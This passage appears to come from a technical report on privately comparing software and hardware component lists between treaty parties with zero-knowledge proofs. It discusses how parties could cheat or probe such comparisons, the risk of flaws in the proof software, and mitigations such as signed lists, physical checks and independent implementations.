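A private comparison only processes the lists that the parties enter. In the example with a score of 0.14, a Prover could reduce the score to zero by omitting the ten shared components, or to 10 ÷ 170, or 0.06, by adding 100 invented components to a complete list. All the newer systems have the same weakness. Castiglione and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier can omit a vulnerable package and still produce a valid proof. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier can commit to one program and deliver another.

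A party that signs its list before the comparison will find it hard to disown the list later, but it could sign an honest list and enter a different one into the protocol. The protocol would have to check that the two lists match, either with another zero-knowledge proof or by running on a computer that both sides have inspected.

A physical check can show whether the signed list matches the device, but it conflicts with secrecy. If the Verifier's own laboratory examines every component of a chip, the Verifier has seen the inventory and no longer needs a private comparison. A laboratory in a third country could do the examination instead. The parties could also use random checks, which nobody seems to have tried for this purpose. An inspector would pick one file or chip from the device, and the Prover would have to prove that it is on the committed list. Checking only entries from the list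 against the device would miss any component the list omits.

#### Learning the list through repeated questions

A curious party can use the protocol to test guesses. If the Verifier enters one real component and 39 invented ones, one match shows that the Prover has the real component. Repeating this with different names would gradually reveal the Prover's list. Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same problem with TrustBOM and suggest limiting the number of requests.

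Public information about dependencies makes each answer more revealing, because if a package is present, the packages it depends on are probably present too. Sorger and colleagues estimated that one proof of presence reveals on average 17 further components for JavaScript packages and 120 for Rust packages, while a proof of absence rules out only about one more. These are upper limits based on popular packages. Firmware written in C should leak less because nobody keeps a central record of its dependencies.

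Signed and physically checked lists would prevent most of this probing, because each party would have to use the same list every time and could include only components that are actually in its devices. Honest updates would still leak some information. If the Verifier adds one library to the tap and the number of matches rises from 10 to 11 while the Prover's list stays the same, the Verifier knows that the Prover has that library. Strict limits on comparisons therefore conflict with the advice in *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* to repeat the check at every important change. A reasonable compromise is to collect several updates and compare the lists once for all of them, except after an urgent security fix.

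#### Flaws in the comparison software

TrustBOM depends on a program called RISC Zero to produce its proofs. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in RISC Zero that let a dishonest supplier forge proofs of false statements. Nguyen and colleagues describe the program as mature and regularly audited, yet it still had this flaw, so a treaty body should expect similar flaws in whatever software it chooses.

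A flaw in the comparison software could expose both parties' inventories or hide a shared library in every pair of layers at once, though it would not directly let anyone forge a tap's readings. Zero-knowledge sets are newer and less familiar to most engineers than ordinary encryption, so fewer people are qualified to review the code.

| Problem | Does a signed list help? | Does a physical check help? |
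|---|---|---|
| Omitted or invented components | It makes the false list hard to disown | Yes, if the laboratory can recognise the components |
| A different list in the protocol | Yes, if the protocol checks its input against the signed list | No |
| Probing with made-up lists | Yes, because the list stays fixed | Yes, because every entry must match a real part |
| Leaks from honest updates | No | No |
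| A flaw in the comparison software | No | No |

For the last problem, each party could write its own implementation of the protocol and run both on the same lists. Different answers would reveal many errors, though the two teams might make the same mistake. The parties should first test both programs on invented lists with a known overlap. The comparison software needs its own SBOM, since it may well use the same cryptographic library as the tap and the sensor.
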